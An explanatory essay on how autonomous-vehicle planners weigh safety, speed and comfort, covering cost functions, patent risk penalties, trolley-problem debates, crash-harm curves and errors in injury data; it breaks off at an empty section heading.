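# Measuring ethical trade-offs in autonomous vehicle decisions: the competing methods and why none is agreed

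## Ethical trade-offs in ordinary driving and in crashes

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), software does all the driving, at least within set conditions such as a mapped district of a city. The ethics of AVs concerns how that software ought to treat the people its driving endangers: its own passengers, the occupants of other cars, and vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and anyone else without a vehicle body for protection. The best-known part is the crash dilemma, in which the car must hit one person or another. Much of the rest concerns routine driving, such as how early to slow down for a crossing and how much room to leave a bicycle. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) treats both as part of the "moral design problem" of which values an AV's decision-making algorithm ought to reflect.

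### How the software picks a movement

Driving software runs in a loop, many times a second. It uses measurements from cameras, radar and laser rangefinders to estimate where everything nearby is and how fast it is moving, then predicts where it will all be over the next few seconds. Each prediction covers a range of possibilities, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait. A planner then generates candidate trajectories, each a planned path with speeds, such as holding the lane at the present speed, easing off a little, or shifting half a metre to the left. It scores each one with a cost function, where lower is better. The car drives the first fraction of a second of the lowest-scoring trajectory, and the loop starts again with fresh measurements. Some planners use an optimiser to search for a trajectory instead of comparing a list of candidates, but they also need a cost function.

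A bare-bones cost function might be

$$C(\tau) = w_R\,R(\tau) + w_T\,T(\tau) + w_D\,D(\tau)$$

where τ is a trajectory, R its risk, T the time it loses and D the discomfort of its braking and swerving. Each w is a weight, the multiplier that sets how much one term counts against the others. Double the weight on risk and the car hangs back at junctions. Halve it and the car pushes in. Until somebody has set the weights, the question of which trajectory is best has no answer.

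Other systems learn to drive by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find the actions that collect the most reward over time. The reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed. It gives points for progress, deducts many for a collision and deducts fewer for jerking the passengers about. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, considered a partially observed Markov decision process the most likely mathematical model for such an AV. The system cannot see the whole state of the world at any moment (a van may be hiding a child), so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A policy maps beliefs to actions, and training adjusts the policy over many episodes towards the largest expected sum of rewards, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. In Roff's example, a tired academic with a paper to finish would get an immediate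 reward from a nap, but a larger total reward from coffee, a finished paper and an early night. Exact solutions often require too much computation, so engineers approximate, and an approximate policy is not guaranteed to be the best one even by its own reward function. The weights are harder to see in a trained system than in a planner with an explicit formula, but someone still wrote them into the reward function before training began.

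Both kinds of function need a measure of danger, usually risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. Harm is an estimate of how badly the collision would hurt a person, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

$$R = p \times H$$

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected collision severity. Under this definition, a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision with harm 0.5 carries the same risk, 0.00005, as a one-in-20,000 chance of a collision with harm 1. Because vehicles can collide at many angles and speeds, the paper computes risk by integrating severity over the positions, headings and speeds at which two vehicles would overlap.

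Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity is already an ethical choice. A utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two. Krügel and Uhl (2024) observe in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that it is less clear that a utilitarian must prefer a one-half chance of one death to a one-third chance of two. Multiplying gives 0.5 expected deaths for the first option and 0.67 for the second, so it favours the first. Someone who mainly wants to avoid any death would choose the second, which is less likely to kill anyone.

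### Three trade-offs on an ordinary road

An AV has to trade safety against speed and comfort whenever it approaches a crossing with someone standing beside it. Braking hard for every such person would make the ride very uncomfortable and rear-end collisions more likely, but a car that never braked would eventually kill someone. The car has to do something between these extremes, and the weights it gives to safety, speed and comfort imply how much delay or discomfort its designer would accept for a given reduction in risk.

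Even in ordinary driving, reducing one person's risk can increase another's. Suppose an AV has a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. In the middle of its lane, it has a four-in-a-million chance of touching the truck, with harm 0.4 to its passenger, and a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, with harm 0.8. Moving thirty centimetres to the right halves the chance of touching the truck and doubles the chance of hitting the cyclist. Expected collisions fall from five in a million to four. Total risk, counted as probability times harm, stays at 2.4 millionths, but the cyclist's share rises from a third to two thirds. These figures are invented, but any lane with a neighbour on each side has this structure. An engineer who counts collisions would make the shift and one who adds up risks would be indifferent, but the cyclist would object because their own risk doubles.

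Google engineers were considering this sort of case by 2014. Krügel and Uhl describe a patent from that year on lane positioning, in which the car edges away from a large object such as a truck even if that leaves less room for a smaller object on the other side. The patent also raises the possibility of giving vulnerable road users extra room. These two instructions conflict when the car has a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other.

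Krügel and Uhl put a simplified version of the choice to 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw an AV between two other vehicles and could move it sideways in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved in it. People who cared only about avoiding collisions would have left the AV in the middle. On average, participants moved it slightly towards the vehicle with fewer people inside. Changing the passengers from one on each side to five on one side and one on the other shifted the AV by about six to nine steps. A lone cyclist got slightly more room than a lone car occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Surprisingly, participants who imagined themselves inside the AV chose much the same positions as those who looked on from outside, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. Misunderstanding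 does not explain this, since 92 percent of the people in a follow-up study knew that the middle was safest for the AV. However, the risk was only imagined, and Krügel and Uhl suggested a replication in which participants lose money when "their" car crashes.

Simulations give some idea of how much risk a planner can shift between road users. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested their planner in 683 simulated scenes of junctions, merges and highway traffic, varying whose risk it minimised alongside travel efficiency. In one T-junction scene, the planner that minimised only the AV's own risk turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the planner that averaged the AV's risk with everyone else's stopped and let the car through. Across the scenes, averaging raised the AV's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent compared with minimising only its own, and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent.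 Minimising only other people's risk did worst overall because it put so much risk on the AV. At the T-junctions, it also shortened the distance the AV covered by up to 11 percent, compared with about 1 percent for averaging. The other vehicles did not react to the AV, and the researchers set by hand how well each could predict its movements, so the percentages can't be applied to real streets, though the direction of the result is more believable.

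Obeying a traffic rule can also conflict with preventing harm. On a narrow road with a solid centre line, an AV behind a cyclist can squeeze past, which endangers the cyclist, cross the line, which may be illegal, or stay behind, which takes longer. This one manoeuvre involves all three trade-offs. The essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* contains a thought experiment suggesting that traffic rules matter for more than reducing harm. American road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but in every one of the 10,000 a speeding AV runs a red light and hits a child on a marked school crossing. The author expects the public to focus on lawbreaking robotaxis killing children rather than on the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks they would have good reason. The thought experiment is a good argument against judging a fleet by its total deaths alone, but a slightly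 weaker argument for rules than it seems, because the victims also become younger and more vulnerable, and the horror could come from that or from the lawbreaking.

### The risk penalties in Google's patents

Manufacturers rarely publish their weights. The closest thing to a public example is in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a patent that belonged to Google. In its worked example, a car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and the software must determine whether to pull into the left-hand lane for a better view. The method multiplies the probability of each possible bad event by its "risk magnitude" (how bad the event would be) to get a risk penalty, then adds the penalties to get the risk cost of the move.

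| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
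| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if the route has one, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The total against the move is 8 points without a planned turn and 58 with one. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points, and the move would raise the chance of reading it correctly from 60 to 90 percent, a gain of 30 points. So the car pulls over if it is going straight on (30 − 8 = 22, above a threshold of 10) and stays put if it is turning right (30 − 58 = −28).

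The ratios between magnitudes show the ethical trade-offs. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and spoiling a turn has a magnitude of 50, so hitting one pedestrian counts as much as spoiling 2,000 turns. It also counts as much as five collisions with an oncoming vehicle. The four kinds of collision together contribute 6.5 points to the total, while the detour contributes 50 and so determines the result. This can make sense, because the detour is certain and the collisions are very unlikely, but it would be useful to know whether anyone intended it. The patent's wider list of possible bad events includes a passenger's dislike of a manoeuvre and the annoyance of people in other cars. The patent also allows a crash with a police car or ambulance to have a greater magnitude than a crash with an ordinary vehicle.

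Teller and Lombrozo offered these figures as illustrations, and their method covers only moves made to improve sensing. The patent is not evidence that any car on the road ever used the method. Teller and Lombrozo (2022) obtained a further patent under the same title for Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google's project. Krügel and Uhl read the earlier patents in this family as a plain case of expected-utility reasoning, but noted that the patents don't specify how the magnitudes are set or who sets them.

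### Whether crash dilemmas matter

Public argument about AVs has mostly concerned more dramatic cases. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five workmen or steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues adapted the problem for cars. In their version, an AV can drive on and kill five pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine survey later put choices of this kind to the public. Keeling defines a trolley case by four conditions. The AV has two possible actions, it knows what each will lead to, each spreads benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and it cannot satisfy all of those parties' interests.

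Several critics hold that no real car will ever meet those conditions. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued, in Keeling's summary, that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and that a car going fast enough to be in one has probably lost the control it needs to choose. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argued that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how braking and tyre grip work and how little the car can know in such a moment. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, reported the stronger view of David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for Waymo, that the trolley problem is a myth because an AV should in theory never reach a position from which it cannot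 prevent the accident.

The site itself added a sceptical "Vraiment ?", and the scepticism is justified. Years earlier, the transport researcher Noah Goodall had given a counterexample in which a bus swerves into the AV's lane on a two-lane bridge. The AV can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. However cautious it is, the AV cannot rule out this situation unless it never crosses bridges. Under Davnall's rule, the AV should brake and hit the bus, but the rule covers only the last second or two. It does not specify how fast the AV should have been going or how close it should have been to the oncoming lane.

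A more interesting objection is that trolley cases teach us nothing about such crashes, even if they may happen. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids called reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Trolley cases also leave out who created the danger and whether a manufacturer owes its passengers special protection. Despite the bridge example, Goodall came to urge a shift from trolley problems to risk management.

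Roff objected on technical grounds that an AV makes a long series of choices under uncertainty, never a single choice with known results. A learning system would have to go through hundreds or perhaps thousands of trolley-like episodes before it behaved in one as its makers intended, and the makers would first have to specify which behaviour counts as right. Philosophers have not agreed on that, and asking the public shows only what the public thinks: "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." Himmelreich similarly worried that trolley verdicts naturally take the form of explicit rules, while engineers increasingly rely on neural networks, which contain none. He also thought the exercise answered the wrong question, because in a trolley case one person gives a moral verdict, whereas a society whose members disagree about morality needs a compromise.

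Keeling replies by comparing artificial cases to the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space and collide with perfect elasticity. No such gas exists, but the law is still useful for real ones. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one feature of an action and test whether it matters morally. One such case tests the claim that an AV's only goal should be to minimise harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The AV can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the AV would be obliged to accelerate. Keeling presumes that it is permitted to brake. If so, something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

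The point about risk gets a formal answer. On the standard model of choice under risk, an AV should take the action *a* that satisfies

$$\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here each ω is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, the pedestrian waits), *cr* is the AV's degree of belief in it, *x* is the outcome of the action in that world, and *u* is the moral value of the outcome. Uncertainty enters through *cr*. Trolley cases are about *u*, which has to be settled before anyone can maximise expected utility.

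This is a good answer to the charge of irrelevance, but it gives engineers less than they would want. A trolley case may show that killing is worse than letting die, but not whether it is worse by a factor of 1.1 or 10, and a cost function needs that factor. People's values may also change when outcomes are risky rather than certain. In earlier surveys about certain death, people wanted to ride in cars that would protect them no matter what, while Krügel and Uhl's participants, when asked about risk, accepted some extra danger for the sake of strangers. Keeling could fairly reply that what people prefer is not what morality requires, but the difference is still a problem for anyone who hopes to derive *u* from people's reactions to trolley cases.

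Bonnefon and colleagues offered another defence of the dilemmas, which they called statistical trolleys. A situation that almost never ends in a crash will still produce some crashes if it occurs a million times. If a fleet passes between a truck and a cyclist a billion times, the invented figures from the lane example imply that the thirty-centimetre shift prevents about 2,000 collisions with trucks and adds about 1,000 with cyclists. The designer can estimate the number of added collisions without knowing which cyclists will be hit. Krügel and Uhl fairly object that the aggregate view hides the trade-off between a collision's probability and its severity, so the calculation should keep both. The fleet argument also explains why comparison with human drivers is of limited use. Drivers in an emergency react by reflex, within about two seconds according to *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle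 Ethics*. Programmers have time to get the decision right, and the philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, concluded that they therefore bear more of the responsibility for a bad outcome.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Keeling abandons the idea of programming cars with verdicts from trolley cases, partly because it assumes that a car has information about how many people are in the collision and their chances of survival. Roff considers the trolley problem a distraction, but says engineers must decide openly how to trade off conflicting objectives. Keeling wants philosophers, engineers and other stakeholders to work through those same decisions together. Their exchange suggests that artificial crash scenarios are a decent way to identify which considerations belong in a cost function, but a poor way to determine their weights.

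### What a shared metric would need

Moral theories differ on which considerations should count. Utilitarians judge an action by the total good and harm it produces, so five deaths are worse than one. In duty-based ethics, some actions are wrong even when they produce the better total. Foot argues that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to give aid, so a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five. Rawlsian ethics, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is based on what arrangement people would accept if they did not know which place in it they would occupy, and so gives priority to whoever is worst off. Derek Leben turned this into a rule for crashes, under which the AV compares everyone's chances of survival under each possible action and takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character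 would do, here presumably a careful and considerate driver. This is the hardest of these theories to write as a formula.

Whichever theory prevailed, a metric that rival companies, regulators and the public could all use would need four things, and the Google table has three of them. The first is a harm scale, though a crude one, with collision magnitudes that run from 5,000 to 100,000 but don't separate a bruise from a death. The second is an exchange rate between goals, which counts hitting a pedestrian as equal to 2,000 spoiled turns. The third is a rule for combining the risks of different people. The rule adds them up, so two lane positions with equal totals score the same even if one favours the passenger and the other favours the cyclist.

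There is no accepted source for the weights. They could come from a legislature, crash records, a survey or a moral theory, but in each case people who would have chosen differently would need a reason to accept them. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly to the AV's designer. Their own formula also leaves the choice to the designer, since its weight on risk can be any number greater than zero.

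## Measuring the harm a collision would do

The magnitudes in Google's patents, such as 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, were made-up round numbers. The alternative is to calculate harm from the physics of a crash and records of past crashes, as Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp did in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Their planner, built at the Technical University of Munich, assigns each person in a possible collision a harm value between 0 and 1. It makes a new plan ten times a second and checks many possible collisions each time, so the calculation has to be fast.

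### From speed to injury

The calculation starts with how abruptly the crash would change a person's velocity. Crash investigators call this change Δv ("delta-v"). For road user A in a collision with road user B, it is

$$\Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\qquad\text{with}\qquad u^2 = v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the angle between their directions of travel and *u* is the speed of one relative to the other. This relative speed is zero if they travel the same way at the same speed, and the sum of their speeds if they meet head-on. The fraction divides it between them by mass, and the lighter one gets the larger share. Conservation of momentum gives exactly this result if the two lock together on impact. That is a decent picture of two cars crumpling into each other, but a worse one of a pedestrian, who may fly over the bonnet and then hit the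 road.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 of the car's speed, or about 48 km/h, while the car's velocity changes by 75/1,575 of that speed, or about 2 km/h. If a 1,000 kg car and a 2,500 kg car meet head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h, their relative speed is 100 km/h. The smaller car's velocity changes by about 71 km/h and the larger car's by about 29 km/h.

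A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near 0 to near 1, then turns Δv into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here *c*₀ sets where the curve begins to climb, *c*₁ how steeply it climbs, and *c*<sub>area</sub> adjusts for whether the impact is to the front, side or rear. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these coefficients to a US government database of police-reported crashes, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

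Harm, *H*, is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) ranks a single injury as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (untreatable). A person's MAIS is the level of their worst injury, so MAIS3+ means at least one injury rated 3 or higher. EU countries have adopted MAIS3+ as their common definition of a serious road injury. A harm of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of serious injury or worse, and the chance of any injury is higher.

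*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses the formula to train a driving system by reinforcement learning and gives the coefficients. With speeds in metres per second, *c*₀ is 4.457, *c*₁ is 0.177, and *c*<sub>area</sub> is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear one. Without any adjustment for a frontal impact, these coefficients give the following results.

| Crash | Person | Δv (km/h) | Harm |
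|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h hits a standing pedestrian | Pedestrian | 48 | 0.11 |
| | Car occupant | 2 | 0.013 |
| Head-on, both cars at 50 km/h | Occupant of the 1,000 kg car | 71 | 0.28 |
| | Occupant of the 2,500 kg car | 29 | 0.045 |

The two figures for the pedestrian crash look wrong. Li and Okhrin list no separate coefficients for people outside vehicles, so the figures give the harm to a car occupant with the same Δv. The Munich model avoids this mistake with its second, higher curve.

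Nearly nine tenths of the car occupant's 0.013 in the table is an artefact of the logistic curve, which never reaches zero. With these coefficients, the curve gives a harm of 0.011 even when Δv is zero. Geisslinger (2024) acknowledges this flaw in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis on the Munich planner, but expects it not to matter because no collision has a Δv of zero. However, a car that hits a pedestrian has a Δv very close to zero, so a planner that weighs the two people against each other would give the occupant too much protection.

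Tolksdorf and colleagues instead object that the Munich planner does not account for how the same crash can be much worse for one party than for the other. This seems unfair, since the mass term and the separate curves distinguish between the parties, as the head-on crash shows. Their objection that the planner does not account for how well other people can predict the AV is stronger.

The adjustment for the point of impact is crude. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer one. The method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles, for example one each for the front, middle and rear. Each pair of circles has its own severity function, so a front-to-side crash can score differently from a front-to-rear crash at the same speed. When several pairs touch at once, the method averages their severities, and it runs fast enough for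 real-time planning. The demonstration uses kinetic energy for severity, so the method still needs injury data before it can estimate harm to people.

### Deaths, injuries and years of life

A broken thigh that heals and a fatal head injury both count as MAIS3+. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But the planner's calculation requires a number, and a scale that doesn't separate the two counts them as equal. Injuries below level 3 don't count at all. If a crash would leave twenty bus passengers with sprains and no chance of anything worse, its true MAIS3+ harm is zero. Someone who thinks that no number of sprains adds up to a death may accept this. On a scale that gave each sprain 0.05 and a death 1, the twenty sprains would equal one death.

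The AIS does not settle such questions because it is an ordinal scale, as the European Commission notes. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not twice as bad in any defined sense. Anyone who wants a continuous score has to decide how far apart the levels are. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for AV perception, does this with bands. A crash with at least a 50 percent chance of killing scores between 0.8 and 1. A crash that is less likely to kill but has at least a 50 percent chance of causing a MAIS3+ injury scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The score rises linearly within each band, so ten extra percentage points in the probability of serious injury add 0.12, while ten extra points in the probability of death add only 0.04. Probably no one would defend this ratio as an ethical judgement, and it likely arose because each band looked sensible on its own.

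A planner could count expected deaths instead. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, gives a formula by Joksch for the probability that a collision between two vehicles is fatal:

$$P \approx \left(\frac{\Delta v}{31.74\ \text{m/s}}\right)^4$$

Doubling Δv multiplies the chance of death by sixteen. In the head-on crash, the formula gives a chance of death of about 15 percent in the small car and 0.4 percent in the large one, a ratio of 39. The ratio of their MAIS3+ harms is only about 6.

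Another option is health-adjusted life years, which health economists use to compare medical treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a disability counts as less, depending on how severe the disability is. If someone with 40 healthy years left dies, the loss is 40. If they instead survive with a disability that reduces each year's value by a tenth, the loss is 4.

The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Suppose an AV has two possible paths. One carries a one-in-a-million chance that somebody undergoes the 71 km/h change in velocity, and the other carries a ten-in-a-million chance that somebody undergoes the 29 km/h change. Everyone has 40 years left to live.

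| Expected loss per million trips | Rare violent crash | Commoner mild crash | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS3+ injuries | 0.28 | 0.45 | Rare violent crash |
| Deaths | 0.15 | 0.04 | Commoner mild crash |
| Life years, if a survivor loses 4 | 6.6 | 3.2 | Commoner mild crash |
| Life years, if a survivor loses 20 | 8.7 | 9.8 | Rare violent crash |

The injury and death formulas come from different data and the life years are invented, but counting injuries and counting deaths favor different paths across a wide range of probabilities, whenever the mild crash is between about 6 and 39 times as likely as the violent one. Counting life years can favor either path, and the answer changes when the average survivor loses more than about 16 years. That loss depends on the value given to a year with a disability, so whoever sets that value makes the decision.

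Each measure also has its own weakness. Counting only deaths ignores the many people who survive with serious injuries. Whitten, in a presentation on EU injury data, reports an average of five MAIS3+ injuries for every road death, and the European Commission (2021) attributes half of the total social cost of road accidents to injuries. MAIS3+ includes these people but counts a broken leg the same as a death. Life years account for both injuries and deaths, but they make some people worth less than others. If the person in the violent crash were 80 and had 8 years left, the expected loss on that path would fall from 6.6 to 1.3, and the AV would choose to endanger them. Someone who already has a disability would also lose fewer adjusted years by dying, which many people find repugnant. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude quality of life from their model.

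Most people may not judge harm to be proportional to the probability of injury. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 94 Americans to program an AV that would either swerve into a tunnel wall, endangering the driver, or continue towards five pedestrians. The driver and the pedestrians always faced the same chance of serious injury, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent. A planner that minimises expected injuries would always swerve, because continuing endangered five times as many people. Participants became less willing to swerve as the risk rose. This may be self-interest, as participants imagined themselves as the driver. The question also grouped death with serious injury, as MAIS3+ does, so we can't tell from the answers which one participants feared.

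The Munich model leaves out property damage because Geisslinger and colleagues think personal injury must clearly come first. But that only requires that property never outweigh injury. A planner with no term for property would have no reason to choose between hitting a hedge and hitting an empty parked car. In practice, the AV can't tell how many people are in a car, so a model that assumes an occupant will protect empty cars too. The Munich model also leaves out animals.

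### Age, sex and helmets

Injury predictions would be more accurate if they used facts about the person. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists age, the size and type of the vehicle, and impact speed as influences on a pedestrian's injuries. It treats age and vehicle type as fixed, partly to simplify the ethics, and models only speed. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave out age, along with sex, in line with German and EU restrictions on weighing people by personal characteristics.

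A model that ignores age and uses an injury-risk curve for the average adult underestimates the risk to older people, because the same blow is more likely to seriously injure an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old. An AV relying on that model would leave older people less room than it should. People who say that an AV "should consider age" could mean accounting for frailty, which would protect older people more, or counting life years, which would protect them less. Similarly, women in cars have tended to suffer worse injuries than men in comparable crashes, so a model that included sex would shift some of the risk towards men.

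The objection to accounting for frailty is that it ranks people. Two pedestrians at the same distance from the car would get different amounts of room because of something neither of them chose and that can only be guessed from camera images. A planner might partly avoid this by using frailty to choose a speed but not to choose whom to pass more closely, since slowing down near a frail pedestrian usually lowers the risk to everyone nearby. This would not help when slowing down endangers somebody behind the car.

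Protective gear is different because people choose to wear it. Suppose an AV has to pass between two cyclists and, if it keeps to the middle, has a 10-in-a-million chance of hitting each. Moving slightly to one side raises the chance for the nearer cyclist to 13 in a million and lowers the other's to 8. If neither wears a helmet and a collision would do either of them a harm of 0.6, keeping to the middle gives the lower total risk (12 millionths against 12.6). If one wears a helmet that halves the harm to 0.3, moving towards that cyclist gives the lower total (8.7 against 9), so the cyclist who took the precaution becomes more likely to be hit.

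In this example, which uses invented figures, the helmet is still worth wearing. It cuts the wearer's risk from 6 millionths to 3.9 millionths, though it would have cut it to 3 millionths if the car had stayed in the middle. The car's move away from the middle shifts 30 percent of the helmet's benefit to the cyclist without one. A forced choice can leave the wearer worse off. If the AV must hit one of two bareheaded cyclists and picks at random, each has an expected harm of 0.3. If one of them puts on a helmet that reduces the harm of being hit from 0.6 to 0.4, the AV hits that cyclist for certain, and their expected harm rises to 0.4. Unless a helmet at least halves the harm, the cyclist would be safer without it.

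Most people would probably want the software to ignore helmets for this reason. It is less clear whether it should also ignore vehicle mass, which the Δv formula uses. Somebody who buys a heavy car for safety is in much the same position as the cyclist with the helmet, because under the formula they count as better able to withstand a crash. Unlike a helmet, though, a heavy car makes the crash worse for whatever it hits.

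### Errors in the crash records

The Munich curves are based on the Crash Report Sampling System, where police rate injuries on the KABCO scale rather than the AIS. They give each person a letter: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a non-incapacitating one, C for a possible injury and O for none. *KABCO-to-MAIS Translators* (Wang, 2023) sets out the tables that NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, uses to convert these letters into MAIS levels. For instance, a table gives the share of A injuries at each level. Any MAIS3+ probability from this database therefore needs some conversion. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, even NHTSA's updated tables rely on ratios from crashes in the 1980s, because the agency has no newer survey that is as broad.

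The police ratings are also unreliable. *Serious Road injuries* (Yannis and Bos, 2024) reports that police at the scene correctly distinguish serious from slight injuries in about 60 percent of cases. Countries also define "serious" differently, using criteria such as time in hospital, inability to work and long-term disability. Whitten's figure of five serious injuries per death uses the MAIS3+ definition. In police data, the ratio is eight to one in the EU and nearly twenty to one in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands. A harm curve fitted to police reports could therefore look much worse in one country than in another even if the crashes were the same.

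Trained investigators do record AIS levels in a much smaller NHTSA database, the Crash Investigation Sampling System. NHTSA reports that it covered 3,997 crashes in 2023, each of which had to involve a passenger vehicle that needed towing. The published injury levels describe the occupants of those towed vehicles, so they are little help in measuring injuries to pedestrians. *Frontal Crash Reconstruction Compared to Event Data Recorders* (2023) warns that injury probabilities from this database may differ from those of its predecessor, because investigators now measure Δv and code injuries somewhat differently.

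Official injury-risk curves can contradict each other. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses the logistic curves that NHTSA publishes for each injury level, and notes that the curve for any injury is inconsistent with those for worse injuries above a Δv of 85 km/h. The curve for any injury should always be the highest, because it includes the worse injuries.

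Fitting a curve also means deciding which patterns in the data to keep. In the US records, a blow to the driver's side of a car was worse than the same blow to the other side, because the driver's seat is more often occupied. Geisslinger and colleagues made the two sides equal to avoid a bias against front-seat passengers. This is right for estimating how badly a blow would hurt a person sitting there, but it worsens an estimate of how many people the crash would injure on average, because it discards information about how often each seat is occupied.

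### Errors in predicting movement

A planner multiplies harm by the probability of a collision, which depends on where everybody will be in a second or two. The Munich planner predicts this with a neural network, which uses up to two seconds of a road user's past movement to produce a bell-shaped probability distribution around each likely future position. Geisslinger concedes that the distribution does not account for the edges of the road. It assigns some probability to places a vehicle can't reach, which leaves too little for the places it can, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision there. The model also covers only uncertainty about future movement, so the risk figure does not reflect the possibility that the sensors have misjudged where a cyclist is now or missed the cyclist altogether.

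An AV that detects a pedestrian late has too few observations to predict their path well, and may then brake or swerve wrongly (Tolksdorf, 2026). Li and Okhrin avoided this problem in their simulations. Their system predicted the movements of cars with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists it used the paths they actually took, with some random noise added. It therefore trained on advance information about the people a crash would hurt most, which no car on the road would have. Li and Okhrin name proper predictions for pedestrians and cyclists as the next step. They also used the same risk formula to train the system and to grade it, so their results could not reveal an error in the harm curve.

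Engineers often deal with uncertainty by deliberately overestimating danger. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* represents a vehicle with circles that always cover slightly more than the vehicle itself, so the method never underestimates the chance of a collision for a given prediction. This is sensible when the AV only has to avoid one thing, but when it is balancing two people's risks, an overestimate on one side pushes it towards the other. Three equal circles that cover a truck 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide stick out more than a metre on each side, while three circles around a bicycle stick out by about 12 centimetres. Unless the designer uses more circles for the truck, an AV driving between the two will move towards the cyclist because it overestimates the truck's width.

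## Weighing safety against time, comfort and money

To decide how long a car should wait at a crossing, the cost function has to compare the estimated harm with the delay. Cars face this comparison far more often than they face crash dilemmas. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) quotes Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, as saying that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles." He is right that a car makes most of its ethical choices by choosing a speed, but 99% is probably too high, because an AV that moves away from a truck and towards a cyclist shifts risk from one person to another without losing any time.

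### How weights set an exchange rate

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between its terms, even if nobody intended it. In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward function for a simulated car learning to cross junctions with blocked views. The car lost 0.01 points for every time step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for reaching the other side. One collision therefore carried the same penalty as 1,000 time steps, or 200 seconds of delay.

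Suppose this car could make its crossing safer by waiting another ten seconds, which would lower its score by 0.5 points. A collision would turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 10, a difference of 11 points, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 4.5 percentage points. A person who drove like this would crash within days. Although presumably nobody ever decided this, the point values make it worth accepting a 4 percent chance of a crash to save ten seconds.

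The same arithmetic applies to any other term. A highway-driving function from 2019 added 0.5 points for overtaking and subtracted 10 for a collision, so 20 overtakes offset one collision.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

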